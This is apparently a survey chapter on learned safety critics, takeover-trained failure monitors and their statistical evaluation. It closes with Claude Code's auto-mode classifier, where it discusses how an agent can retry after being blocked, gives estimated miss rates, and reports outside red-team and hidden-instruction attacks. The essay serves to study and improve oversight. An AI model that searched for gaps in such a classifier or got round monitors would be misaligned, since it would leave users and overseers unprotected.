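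The user decides how similar is too similar by labelling pairs of images as alike or not. Conformal prediction turns these labels into a threshold that catches a chosen share of the alike pairs, such as 90%. Changing the threshold changes the margin without retraining. In a simulated driving task, with thresholds set for margins of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest distance averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres. The conformal guarantee covers the comparison of images, not the learned policy. The policy kept the car out of the forbidden area in 92% of runs from safe starting points, compared with 91% for a filter trained for a single fixed area.

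A real robot arm that swept small objects across a table, using 30 recorded human movements as commands, also kept the objects out of the forbidden areas almost all the time. The researchers assume, however, that the picture shows something that appeared in the world model's training data.

To show the filter what failure looks like, a picture of the accident the overseer was trying to prevent would work better than the camera image from the moment of the takeover. The takeover image shows a state the overseer could still rescue. The filter would treat that state as the failure and add its own stopping distance in front of it, so the robot would keep the filter's margin on top of the overseer's. But if the takeover succeeded, the accident never happened, so there is no camera image of it.

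## Safety critics trained on failures and on takeovers

A safety critic is a network that estimates how likely an action is to end in failure. Engineers can train it on recorded failures, but when an overseer prevents an accident, there is no failure to record. Where failures would do too much damage, engineers can train the critic on the overseer's takeovers instead. The two kinds of data produce different estimates for the same agent.

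### A recursion for risk

Let $c_t$ be 1 if the state at step $t$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. For an agent that follows policy $\pi$, the critic estimates

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 - c_t)\,\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\big].$$

The risk is 1 at a failure, and everywhere else it is the expected risk of the next step multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 1 and a run ends at its first failure, the risk is the probability of ever failing. With a smaller $\gamma$, distant failures count for less. For example, when $\gamma$ is 0.8 and a crash is certain to happen in five steps, the current risk is $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$.

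Training moves the network's output at each recorded step towards the right side of the equation. In a run that ends in a crash, the final state has a target of 1. Once the network has learned that, the step before gets a target of $\gamma$, and the risk estimate spreads back to earlier steps in the same way. Engineers don't have to choose a blame window, which Expert Intervention Learning requires. If other runs pass through the same early states and end safely, averaging over the runs lowers the estimated risk of those states.

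### Recovery RL

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses a critic to switch between two policies. The task policy is trained only to maximize reward. When it proposes an action whose risk is above a threshold $\varepsilon$, a recovery policy acts instead. The recovery policy is either a network trained to output low-risk actions or a planner that uses a learned dynamics model to find them.

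The discount $\gamma$ and the threshold $\varepsilon$ together determine how early the switch happens. The critic flags a failure that is certain to happen in $k$ steps if $\gamma^k > \varepsilon$. One navigation task used a $\gamma$ of 0.8 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3, which gives five steps of warning. A maze task used 0.5 and 0.15, which gives two. The car at 90 km/h that needs 21 steps to brake would need a $\gamma$ of about 0.945 with a threshold of 0.3. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that raising $\gamma$ too far spread the risk over so much of the map that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

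The critic evaluates the two policies together, so an action counts as risky only if the recovery policy probably can't prevent a failure afterward. This puts the critic's boundary near the point beyond which the robot's own recovery policy can't prevent a failure. If that policy is weak, the boundary should lie further from the danger.

The task policy also has to learn from steps where a recovery action replaced its own. For these steps, the program pairs the task policy's proposed action with the outcome of the recovery action, so the policy learns what happens when it proposes something risky. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

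The researchers staged failures to train the critic. For navigation, they started the robot at various places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In another task, a simulated arm had to lift one block from a group without toppling any, and the researchers added noise to its movements near the blocks. This produced 20,000 steps, of which 363 contained a violation. Recovery RL still performed well with only 1,000 steps, which would include about 18 violations if the proportion stayed the same. It did much worse without any pretraining on staged failures.

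Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by the ratio of successes to violations, after adding one to each count. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a real surgical robot, it was three times as high. The robot had to steer past 3D-printed obstacles using camera images, and each method had only three runs. Most of the competing methods used the same critic with the same pretraining, so the advantage probably comes from the separate recovery policy.

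The ratio can give the same score to robots with very different records. A robot with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10, the same as a robot with 9 successes and no violations. The separate counts are more informative, and they generally show similar success rates with fewer violations.

When Recovery RL did violate a constraint, the recovery policy was often already in control:

| Task | With planner | With network |
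|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block | 98% | 95% |
| Maze | 86% | 83% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 58% | 72% |
| Lifting a block near a moving obstacle | 27% | 55% |
| Surgical robot | not tested | 0% |

Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because a critic that predicts a violation could be used to call a human supervisor when the recovery policy isn't good enough. But on the surgical robot, the only physical robot in the experiments, the task policy was in control at every violation, so the critic would not have triggered a call at those moments.

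An alarm can also come too late to help, and the table counts such cases as failures of the recovery policy. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes this problem in a simulation of a cart balancing a pole. All the mistakes happened after a safety policy had taken over, because the switch came too late. A person called at that point might not have saved the pole either. The results also depended heavily on pretraining. One safety policy made no mistakes in three training runs, while the worst made more than 25.

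### Overestimating risk on purpose

A critic is least reliable for actions that its data rarely contain. If it underestimates their risk, the agent will try them. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, add a term to the training loss that pushes these estimates up:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}[Q] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(Q - \text{target})^2\big].$$

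The second part fits the recursion. The first part lowers the risk of recorded actions and raises the risk of actions that the current policy would choose. If each action had its own entry in a table and the target stayed fixed, the best solution would be

$$Q(a) = \text{target} + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)} - 1\right),$$

where $\beta(a)$ is the share of the data in which the agent took action $a$ in that state.

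Suppose that in a given situation a car overtakes 10% of the time in its data, but now overtakes 40% of the time. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the estimated risk of overtaking rises by 0.15. The car now stays behind 60% of the time instead of 90%, so the estimated risk of staying behind falls by about 0.02. Averaged over the car's current behavior, the critic overestimates the risk by 0.05, so the method is cautious on average but not for every action.

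Before each step, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and looks for one whose risk is below the threshold. If none qualifies, it takes the least risky of them, as the Road Runner agent could. The threshold depends on recent failures:

$$\varepsilon = (1 - \gamma)\,(\chi - \hat{V}),$$

where $\chi$ is the allowed failure probability and $\hat{V}$ the average number of failures per episode in the previous round. If the agent has just failed more often than allowed, $\varepsilon$ is negative and no correctly scaled risk estimate can pass, so the agent always takes the least risky action it finds.

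Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a limit on the failure probability after each policy update, which holds with high probability. It starts from $\chi$, adds the sampling error in $\hat{V}$ and subtracts the critic's average overestimate divided by $1-\gamma$. It then adds a term for the change in the policy:

$$\frac{\gamma\, m\,\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ limits how much the policy may change, and $m$ is the largest change in expected risk that the new policy causes in any state. With invented values of 0.99 for $\gamma$ and 0.01 for both $\delta$ and $m$, this term alone is 14. A probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so the guarantee is useful only if the updates are tiny or the critic overestimates risk by enough to cancel the term.

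The experiments are more convincing. In five simulated tasks, including one in which a four-legged robot had to walk without falling, the method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods and earned similar or higher rewards. The agent still failed sometimes with $\chi$ set to 0. The critic learns what failure is only from a signal that the agent has failed, so the agent has to fail a few times first. Caution about unfamiliar actions also helps little at the start, when nearly everything is unfamiliar.

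### Robot monitors trained on takeovers

Staging failures is acceptable with a simulated cart but not with a car carrying passengers. A group at the University of Texas at Austin built monitors from takeovers instead. *Robot Learning on the Job* describes the group's first system, Sirius, which had no monitor and relied on an operator to watch the robot arm all the time. The operator took about two seconds to react, so the program gave the 15 steps before each takeover their own label. Training excluded those steps from imitation and gave the operator's corrections half of the total weight.

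The group trained its later monitors using the steps before a takeover as examples of failure. Liu and colleagues chose these labels because real failures can be catastrophic in a deployed system. Their classifier has three classes: normal operation of the arm, imminent failure and human control. Human control has its own class because states during a takeover often resemble those just before it, and separating the two made the classifier more accurate.

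This monitor predicts whether upcoming states will resemble those in which the operator stepped in. Liu and colleagues report the 20 to 32% overlap between the steps flagged by the monitor and those flagged by the person, but no false-alarm or miss rates. An overlap of 25% could come from a monitor that flags everything the person flagged plus three times as many other steps, or from one that flags a quarter of the person's steps and nothing else. If monitor and person flagged equally many steps, the monitor would have missed 52 to 66% of the person's steps, and the same share of its alarms would have been false.

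Those rates may understate how good the monitor is. An alarm that starts and stops a second before the takeover counts as both a false alarm and a miss, even though the operator might need that early warning.

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* presents a multi-task successor that also labels the steps before takeovers as failures. The monitor's agreement with human interventions ranged from 45% for turning off a tap to 99% for setting up a coffee mug. Again, the paper doesn't report separate rates for misses and false alarms. If the score only measures how much of the person's intervention the monitor caught, a monitor that always raised an alarm would score 100%.

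This monitor also checks for unfamiliar states, and the check becomes more tolerant as people take over less, because the system uses the share of human control as a sign of how good the robot is. After the first round, however, people watch only when the monitor alerts them. If the monitor misses a danger, nobody takes over, which makes the robot look better and could loosen the check further. This loop did no obvious damage in the experiments, where the robots and people together succeeded in more than 95% of runs, but the experiments lasted only three rounds.

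A falling takeover rate is limited as evidence in the same way. In *ARMADA* (2025), a system with automatic failure detection reduced the share of human intervention by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. Its share started higher because the system rewinds the robot before asking for help. These figures measure the reduction in human work, not the number of failures the detector missed.

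Researchers can measure a monitor's miss rate by testing it on runs that were allowed to fail. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tests a monitor called FIPER, which raises an alarm only when the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its policy is very uncertain about what to do. FIPER predicted 91% of failures, a miss rate of 9%. A version that needs only one of the two signs catches more failures, and catches them earlier, but raises many more false alarms. The paper recommends this version where a failure could hurt someone.

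*ReAP* (2026) trains a monitor on whole successful and failed runs. The target stays at 0 throughout a successful run and rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a failed one. Halfway through a failed run, the target is therefore 0.5, whether the robot has already made its mistake or is still doing fine. These targets are crude, but they don't require anyone to label when the mistake happened.

### A thousand runs without a crash

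Suppose an overseer watches 1,000 runs and takes over in 50 of them, and no run crashes. If the overseer had not intervened, 20 of those 50 runs would have crashed, so the crash risk without supervision is 2%. The log doesn't show which 20. Statisticians call such data censored because observation stops before the outcome.

This log contains no failures, so a failure critic trained on it learns a risk of 0%. The recursion has worked correctly, because it estimates the risk of the policy that produced the data, and that policy included the overseer. More supervised data would not correct the estimate. If 1,000 independent supervised runs contain no crashes, the crash rate under supervision is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The rate without supervision is nearly seven times that limit.

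A takeover critic treats every takeover as a failure, so it counts the 30 needless takeovers along with the 20 that prevented a crash and learns a risk of 5%.

The two critics differ only in the value $q$ they assign to a run at the moment of takeover. The right value is the probability that the run would have ended in a crash:

| Critic | Value of $q$ at a takeover | Learned risk per run |
|---|---|---|
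| Failure critic | 0 | 0% |
| Takeover critic | 1 | 5% |
| Critic that knows the true average | 0.4 | 2% |

The log alone shows only that the unsupervised risk in these runs was between 0% and 5%. The takeover critic estimates it at 5%, the cautious end of that range. Like the critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, it overestimates risk, but the size of its error depends on how readily the overseer takes over.

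Knowing the average $q$ corrects the total but not the individual estimates. Suppose half the runs involve a roundabout, where the instructor is impatient, and half involve a cyclist:

| | Roundabout | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 500 | 500 |
| Takeovers | 30 | 20 |
| Would have crashed | 3 | 17 |
| Takeover critic | 6% | 4% |
| Takeover critic times 0.4 | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| True risk | 0.6% | 3.4% |

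A blocker with a threshold of 5% would stop the car at roundabouts but let it pass cyclists. Multiplying the predicted risks by 0.4 gives the right total of 20 crashes, but still rates roundabouts as riskier than passing cyclists, when the reverse is true.

In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, severity raises the chance of a takeover, so it can also distort the order. A takeover critic would rate a glass jar as riskier than a plastic cup even if the robot dropped both equally often. This rating is useful for limiting expected harm but misleading as an estimate of the probability of failure.

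The data from Sirius were censored. The robot and operator together completed every task, so the log contained only runs that ended in success. A standard method that learns values from recorded data did much worse on this log than Sirius, even though the researchers gave it small rewards for human control and small penalties for the steps before takeovers. *Robot Learning on the Job* attributes this to the difficulty of learning values from data without failed runs.

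### Scoring one critic by the other's labels

A fair comparison would train one critic on failures and another on takeovers for the same task, then test both against what happens without an overseer. A brief search found no such study, including among work from 2025 and 2026.

Liu and colleagues come closest. They compared their monitor with ThriftyDAgger, which combines a check for unfamiliar states with a risk estimate learned from runs that include failures. The table shows how far each method's alarms overlapped with human interventions:

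| Task | Trained on takeovers | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 28% | 15% |
| Threading (simulated) | 32% | 4% |
| Packing coffee pods | 21% | 9% |
| Assembling gears | 26% | 20% |

Liu and colleagues observed that ThriftyDAgger's critic rated the robot as safer as it progressed through its task. With a fixed threshold, the critic therefore raised false alarms at the start and missed problems near the end. This is a real defect, but the test measures agreement with takeovers, which their own monitor had learned to predict.

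The same problem affects a result in *UniIntervene*, where a predictor trained to detect failures predicted interventions poorly. Its F1 score was 0.33 for inserting a memory module into a computer and 0.25 for folding a towel. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that matched an intervention and the share of interventions that the predictor caught.

In the example of 1,000 runs, even a perfect crash predictor would score badly on this test. It would flag only the 20 runs that were going to crash. Every flagged run would be a takeover, but the predictor would catch only 40% of the takeovers, for an F1 of 0.57. A perfect takeover predictor scored against crashes would also get 0.57. The low scores in *UniIntervene* may therefore partly reflect a mismatch between the labels, though the paper also reports that the predictor was unreliable when failures were hard to see.

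### Finding out what would have happened

Engineers can sometimes restore the moment of takeover in a simulator and let the agent continue. Running 20 continuations for each of the 50 takeovers would take only 1,000 short runs and give a separate estimate of $q$ for each takeover. *RESCUE* (2026) uses this idea to test alarms. It restores the simulator and the robot's policy at checkpoints during a run and compares the outcomes of different actions across 128,340 branches. It also identifies the last checkpoint from which the robot can still recover, so it can show that an alarm was accurate but late.

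For takeovers on a real road, someone first has to rebuild the scene. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reconstructs takeover scenarios so that a driving model can practise in them, and the same reconstructions could show what the model would have done if nobody had stepped in. Their accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. If the simulator gets one outcome in ten wrong, it will predict 18 of the 20 crashes that would have happened and 3 that would not. The estimated risk is then 2.1%, close to the true 2%, even though five of the 50 labels are wrong.

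Without a simulator, a reviewer can watch a recording of each takeover and judge whether a crash was coming. At two minutes each, 50 takeovers take less than two hours. The reviewer has more time than the overseer had but still has to guess the outcome. Suppose reviewers recognize 90% of the takeovers that prevented a crash and wrongly flag 20% of the others. They will report $18 + 6 = 24$ prevented crashes. If engineers know these error rates, they can solve

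$$0.9\,x + 0.2\,(50 - x) = 24$$

and recover the true number, $x = 20$. They could measure the error rates by showing reviewers simulated runs with known outcomes. This corrects the total but, again, not the label of any single takeover.

A third approach is to collect takeovers from runs known to fail. In *FailPoint-X* (2026), a program restores ten moments from each recorded failure of a simulated robot and lets an operator try to rescue the run within 90 seconds. The outcome without each takeover is therefore known. The dataset has 2,823 such attempts, all by one operator. Comparing successful and unsuccessful rescues could show how late a takeover can start and still succeed, at least for that operator.

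But the program picks the moment of each takeover, so the data don't show when a person would have stepped in. They also contain no needless takeovers, because every run was going to fail. They would complement ordinary takeovers well. A critic could use the estimated $q$ for takeovers that someone has simulated or reviewed, and a value of 1 for recorded failures and all other takeovers. It would start out as cautious as a takeover critic and become more accurate as more takeovers are simulated or reviewed.

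An accurate critic can still do harm if the response to its alarms is poor. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a simple rule for AI agents. If intervening rescues a share $r$ of failing runs and ruins a share $d$ of good ones, it helps only when the agent's failure rate is above

$$p^* = \frac{d}{r + d}.$$

If $r$ is 40% and $d$ is 5%, the threshold is about 11%. All three estimates from the 1,000 runs fall below it, so none of them justifies intervening under the rule. But the rule gives a ruined run the same weight as a failed one. If a crash is 100 times worse than a needless interruption, $r$ counts 100 times as much and the threshold drops to about 0.12%. The true risk of 2% and the takeover critic's estimate of 5% are then high enough to justify intervening, but the failure critic's estimate of 0% is still too low.

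The paper recommends measuring $r$, $d$ and the failure rate in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with the intervention switched on for some tasks and off for others. This suits an agent that fails often, on tasks where failure is harmless. If the true failure rate is 2%, there is a 13% chance that 100 runs without intervention would include no failures, and on a public road each failure would be a crash.

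## When the human can stop watching

Before engineers remove the human overseer, they need to know how often the learned constraint will fail to prevent a catastrophe on its own. They usually have to rule out failure rates far below 2%, but a pilot of 100 runs can easily miss even a 2% rate.

### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose a blocker misses a share $p$ of catastrophic actions. If engineers test it on $n$ independent catastrophic actions, it stops all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. This probability falls below 5% when

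$$n \ln(1-p) < \ln 0.05 \approx -3, \qquad \text{or roughly} \qquad p > \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a blocker has no misses in $n$ test cases, engineers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is at most about $3/n$, which is 2.5% for 120 cases. The cases have to be new, because a blocker's record on its training data is weak evidence of its miss rate.

Ruling out a miss rate above one in a million takes 3 million cases without a miss. The Pong overseer needed about four and a half hours to collect 120, so collecting 3 million at that pace would take nearly 13 years without a break. A single miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about $4.7/n$, so the same claim would then require 4.7 million cases.

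The rate of accidents also depends on how often the agent attempts a catastrophe. The trained Pong agent attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode, so a blocker that misses 2.5% of attempts would let one through about every 3,300 episodes. That may be good enough for some tasks, but both the attempt rate and the miss rate can change.

As the Road Runner agent showed, the miss rate can rise even if nobody touches the blocker. It is an average over the catastrophes that the agent happens to attempt:

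$$p = \sum_i w_i\, m_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the share of attempts that are of kind $i$ and $m_i$ is the blocker's miss rate for that kind. Suppose a blocker stops everything except one odd kind of catastrophe, which makes up one attempt in a thousand. It has an 89% chance of passing a test of 120 cases. If the agent later uses the odd kind in half its attempts, the miss rate rises from 0.1% to 50%.

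The bound is still useful after a small change in the agent. If no kind of catastrophe becomes more than $K$ times as common, the miss rate can't grow by more than a factor of $K$, so the bound becomes $3K/n$. In the example $K$ is 500, which makes the bound useless. Engineers rarely know $K$ in advance, so the safe course is to repeat the test for every new version of the agent.

### An agent that asks for help

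Instead of leaving altogether, the person could stay within reach and let the agent call. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work out when this can succeed. At each of $T$ steps, their agent sees an input $x_t$ and either picks an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability that the step passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent's regret is

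$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The first product is the mentor's chance of getting through all $T$ steps without a catastrophe, and the second is the agent's. The agent never observes the payoffs, just as a pupil who squeezes past a cyclist doesn't find out how likely a collision was.

As $T$ grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help should shrink to zero. The agent would then rarely need its mentor and would be almost as safe as the mentor is, so a careless mentor may produce an equally careless agent.

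To act alone, the agent has to apply old answers to new situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume *local generalization*, which means that replacing the mentor's answer for $x$ with the answer for a similar input $x'$ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L\lVert x - x' \rVert$. For example, if $L$ is 0.01 per metre, using the instructor's answer for a gap of 1.8 metres at a gap of 1.7 metres adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk. The assumption fails if the distance measure omits something important. For instance, a dry road and an icy one may look almost identical to a camera but require very different speeds.

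Even with this assumption, the task is impossible in general. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own right answer, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 requests for help, and $L$ is 1 on inputs between 0 and 1. The agent never gets an answer in at least 90% of the sections, and there it can only guess between two actions. Each wrong guess carries a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe on average, but the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, which leaves it about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

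The mentor's policy must therefore be simple enough to learn from limited data. "Brake if the gap is below some distance" is simple enough, but a separate rule for each of 10,000 sections isn't. For many simple policies, the theorem also requires that no group of inputs be more than a fixed number of times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. This limit plays much the same role as $K$ in the test of the blocker.

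The agent keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor. At each step it proposes an action, then finds the most similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If the distance between that situation and the current one is more than a threshold $\varepsilon$, the agent asks the mentor for help. It also asks on a small random share of steps to keep correcting the weights.

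*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound for a later version of this algorithm. If the agent is expected to disagree with the mentor on at most $R$ steps when it acts alone, the added probability of catastrophe, summed over all steps, is at most $L\varepsilon R$. With $L$ at 0.01 per metre, $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 metres and $R$ at 20, the bound is 2%. Halving $\varepsilon$ halves the bound, but covering the space of situations can then take $2^n$ times as many requests, where $n$ is the number of features that describe a situation, so ten features can require 1,024 times as many.

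### How rare the requests become

Both papers prove that the share of steps with a request goes to zero, but it can do so extremely slowly. The table shows how the bounds scale for a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Features | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

With ten features, the 2025 bound on the share of steps where the agent asks for help falls to 1% only after $10^{44}$ steps. These are worst-case limits, so a real agent might ask far less often. But the total number of requests the bound allows keeps growing even as their share falls. With one feature, it rises from about 32,000 in a million steps to a million in a hundred million steps. The mentor can therefore do other things between requests but must always remain available.

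The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts, which is realistic for a surgical robot that can pause but not for a car at motorway speed. The agent has to measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. No such detector exists, and they say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

The main advance over the 2024 paper is to let actions have lasting effects. The agent in the earlier model only had to avoid catastrophe, but in the later one it also has to earn reward, it is never reset, and a bad action can trap it permanently in a poor state. The proof treats the agent's influence on later states as a kind of catastrophe risk. If an algorithm adds at most $R$ to that risk under every payoff function the assumptions allow, it earns at most $(T+1)R$ less than the mentor would from the same start.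 Since $R$ goes to zero as $T$ grows, so does the average loss per step.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) remove the mentor. Their agent can only follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining is always safe, but the agent learns nothing from it. They prove that an agent that always acts on its first step can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can learn safely, and the best option is to abstain every time. The assumption that abstaining is safe doesn't always hold for a car, because stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous.

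Researchers have also begun to test requests for help in practice. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which an agent must decide when to hand control to a simulated expert it never met in training. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), a robot learns to ask when help is likely to be useful, based on how much past interventions helped and how well it is progressing alone. In simulation and a study with a physical robot, this method reduced unnecessary alerts and gave novices better support without making experts perform worse. Unfamiliarity doesn't always indicate when help would be useful. For example, a robot stuck behind a familiar door needs help, but the theory's distance check wouldn't trigger a request.

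### Predicting takeovers in cars

Carmakers already employ people to watch automated cars and take over. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that these takeovers, called disengagements, are much more frequent than serious accidents, which makes them attractive as data. Like other takeover data, disengagement records include needless interventions and omit dangers that nobody noticed.

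In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) built an early failure predictor without using disengagement data. They trained a network to predict steering and speed from video, then compared its predictions with what a human driver had done. They called a scene hazardous if the two differed by more than a set amount at any time in the next two seconds. A second network learned to predict these scenes, so that the car could ask the driver to take over.

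About 150,000 recorded sequences were split into three parts, one to train the driving network, one to train the failure predictor and one to test both. The predictor needed its own part because the driving network made unrealistically few errors on the data it had learned from.

The researchers compared their predictor with a system that handed over at regular intervals for the same total time. The gain in safety depended heavily on how they defined a failure:

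| Share of manual driving | Failure = 5° or 2 km/h off | Failure = 10° or 5 km/h off |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +7% | +53% |
| 25% | +19% | +154% |
| 40% | +35% | +350% |

The gain presumably compares the failures that remain, because otherwise the largest figure would mean that the predictor avoided more failures than there were. If so, with the looser definition and 25% manual driving, the predictor left about 30% of the failures and regular handovers left 75%. But these failures were disagreements with a human rather than dangers, and many occurred at junctions, where the network had no information about which way the driver wanted to go.

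In 2020, Kuhn and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich used real disengagements to predict failures. *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* presents a method that treats the car as a black box and learns from up to ten seconds of sensor data before each disengagement. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* adds camera images and uses takeovers by the car's own safety systems as well as by people. According to TUM's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, every potentially critical moment on a test drive provides a new training example that all the cars in a fleet can learn from.

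Reported accuracy was above 85% up to seven seconds ahead, with false alarms on 20% of the uneventful sequences. The data contained about 2,500 interventions in 14 hours, or one every 20 seconds, so it probably consisted of clips from around the interventions rather than ordinary drives. False alarms would matter much more in ordinary driving, where interventions are rarer. Suppose a monitor checks every ten seconds, catches 85% of interventions and raises a false alarm in 20% of the other checks. If the car needs one intervention an hour, the driver gets about 72 false alarms an hour, and only about one alarm in 85 is correct. A driver would soon ignore the alarms. The monitor could still help choose which recordings to review.

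*Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, a later paper in the same line of work, trained a predictor on the car's planned routes. The data came from more than 2,600 disengagements during over six months of BMW test drives, because no public data were available. Public data have since become available. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) uses ADAS-TO, a public dataset with video and vehicle signals from drivers' takeovers from driver-assistance systems. Part of the dataset can be used to compare takeovers with episodes in which the driver left the assistance on. The *BATON* benchmark (2026) covers both takeovers and moments when drivers hand control to the car.

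More data won't settle whether a takeover means the car would have failed. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Tesla users reported taking over before a manoeuvre because they felt uncomfortable or didn't trust the car. One driver, waiting to turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic, preferred to accelerate himself because he didn't want to find out what the car would do. A predictor trained on such cases would treat them all as failures, as any takeover critic would.

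### Automatic approval in coding agents

Claude Code is a program in which Anthropic's language model writes and runs software on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user to approve or block each command or file change. In *auto mode*, a classifier makes most of these decisions instead.

The classifier in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* replaces an overseer, as the Atari blocker did, but Anthropic didn't train it on users' approvals. It is a language model that applies written rules. These include more than twenty default rules for blocking actions, such as mass deletions and sending internal data elsewhere, along with exceptions and a list of what the user trusts. Anthropic later used human decisions to test the classifier, collecting 52 dangerous actions that an employee had refused during a session or someone had flagged afterwards.

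Read-only tools and edits to files inside the project skip the classifier, because they are harmless or easy to undo. For everything else, a quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one stopped:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
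| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check makes auto mode far less annoying but more than doubles the number of misses. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It may also be higher than measured, because Anthropic tuned the first check on the same cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. So the rules described the hazards fairly well, and the difficulty was in working out what a particular person had meant.

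When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can try another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program returns to the user. This limits the kind of search for gaps that defeated the Road Runner blocker, but three tries may be enough to find one. If each attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time. An agent that accepts the block and looks for a safer method poses much less risk.

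In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its plans. The main evidence in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. During the task, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of them.

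| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Adding their review to the classifier would therefore have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Their attention also faded during a session, and they caught about 17% early on but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

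These results help explain why written rules may work better here than rules learned from users. In the experiment, 86% of the human labels on dangerous commands were "safe". A blocker trained on those labels would have learned to approve dangerous commands. Outside the experiment, users approve 97% of requests, and nobody can tell from the log which requests they checked carefully before approving.

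The testers weren't working on their own projects, however, and had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Anthropic claims that auto mode is safer than typical use of permission requests, but still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so people seem to pay attention when they face fewer and larger decisions.

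Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions.

Outside testers tried to get past the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, shared some successful attacks, and Anthropic used them to improve the classifier. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% over all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw. This is an encouraging sign that the classifier will miss fewer new attacks of a similar kind, but attacks designed against the improved version would again change the mix of attacks it faces.

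Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test attacks hidden in material that the agent reads. With auto mode on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models. The $3/n$ rule would put the success rate below 0.4%, but the attempts were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios. If the repetitions tend to turn out alike, $n$ is closer to 72 and the limit closer to 4%. With auto mode's safeguards off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average, so the test provides little evidence of what the classifier adds. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which has since been updated.

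### Spot checks after the handover

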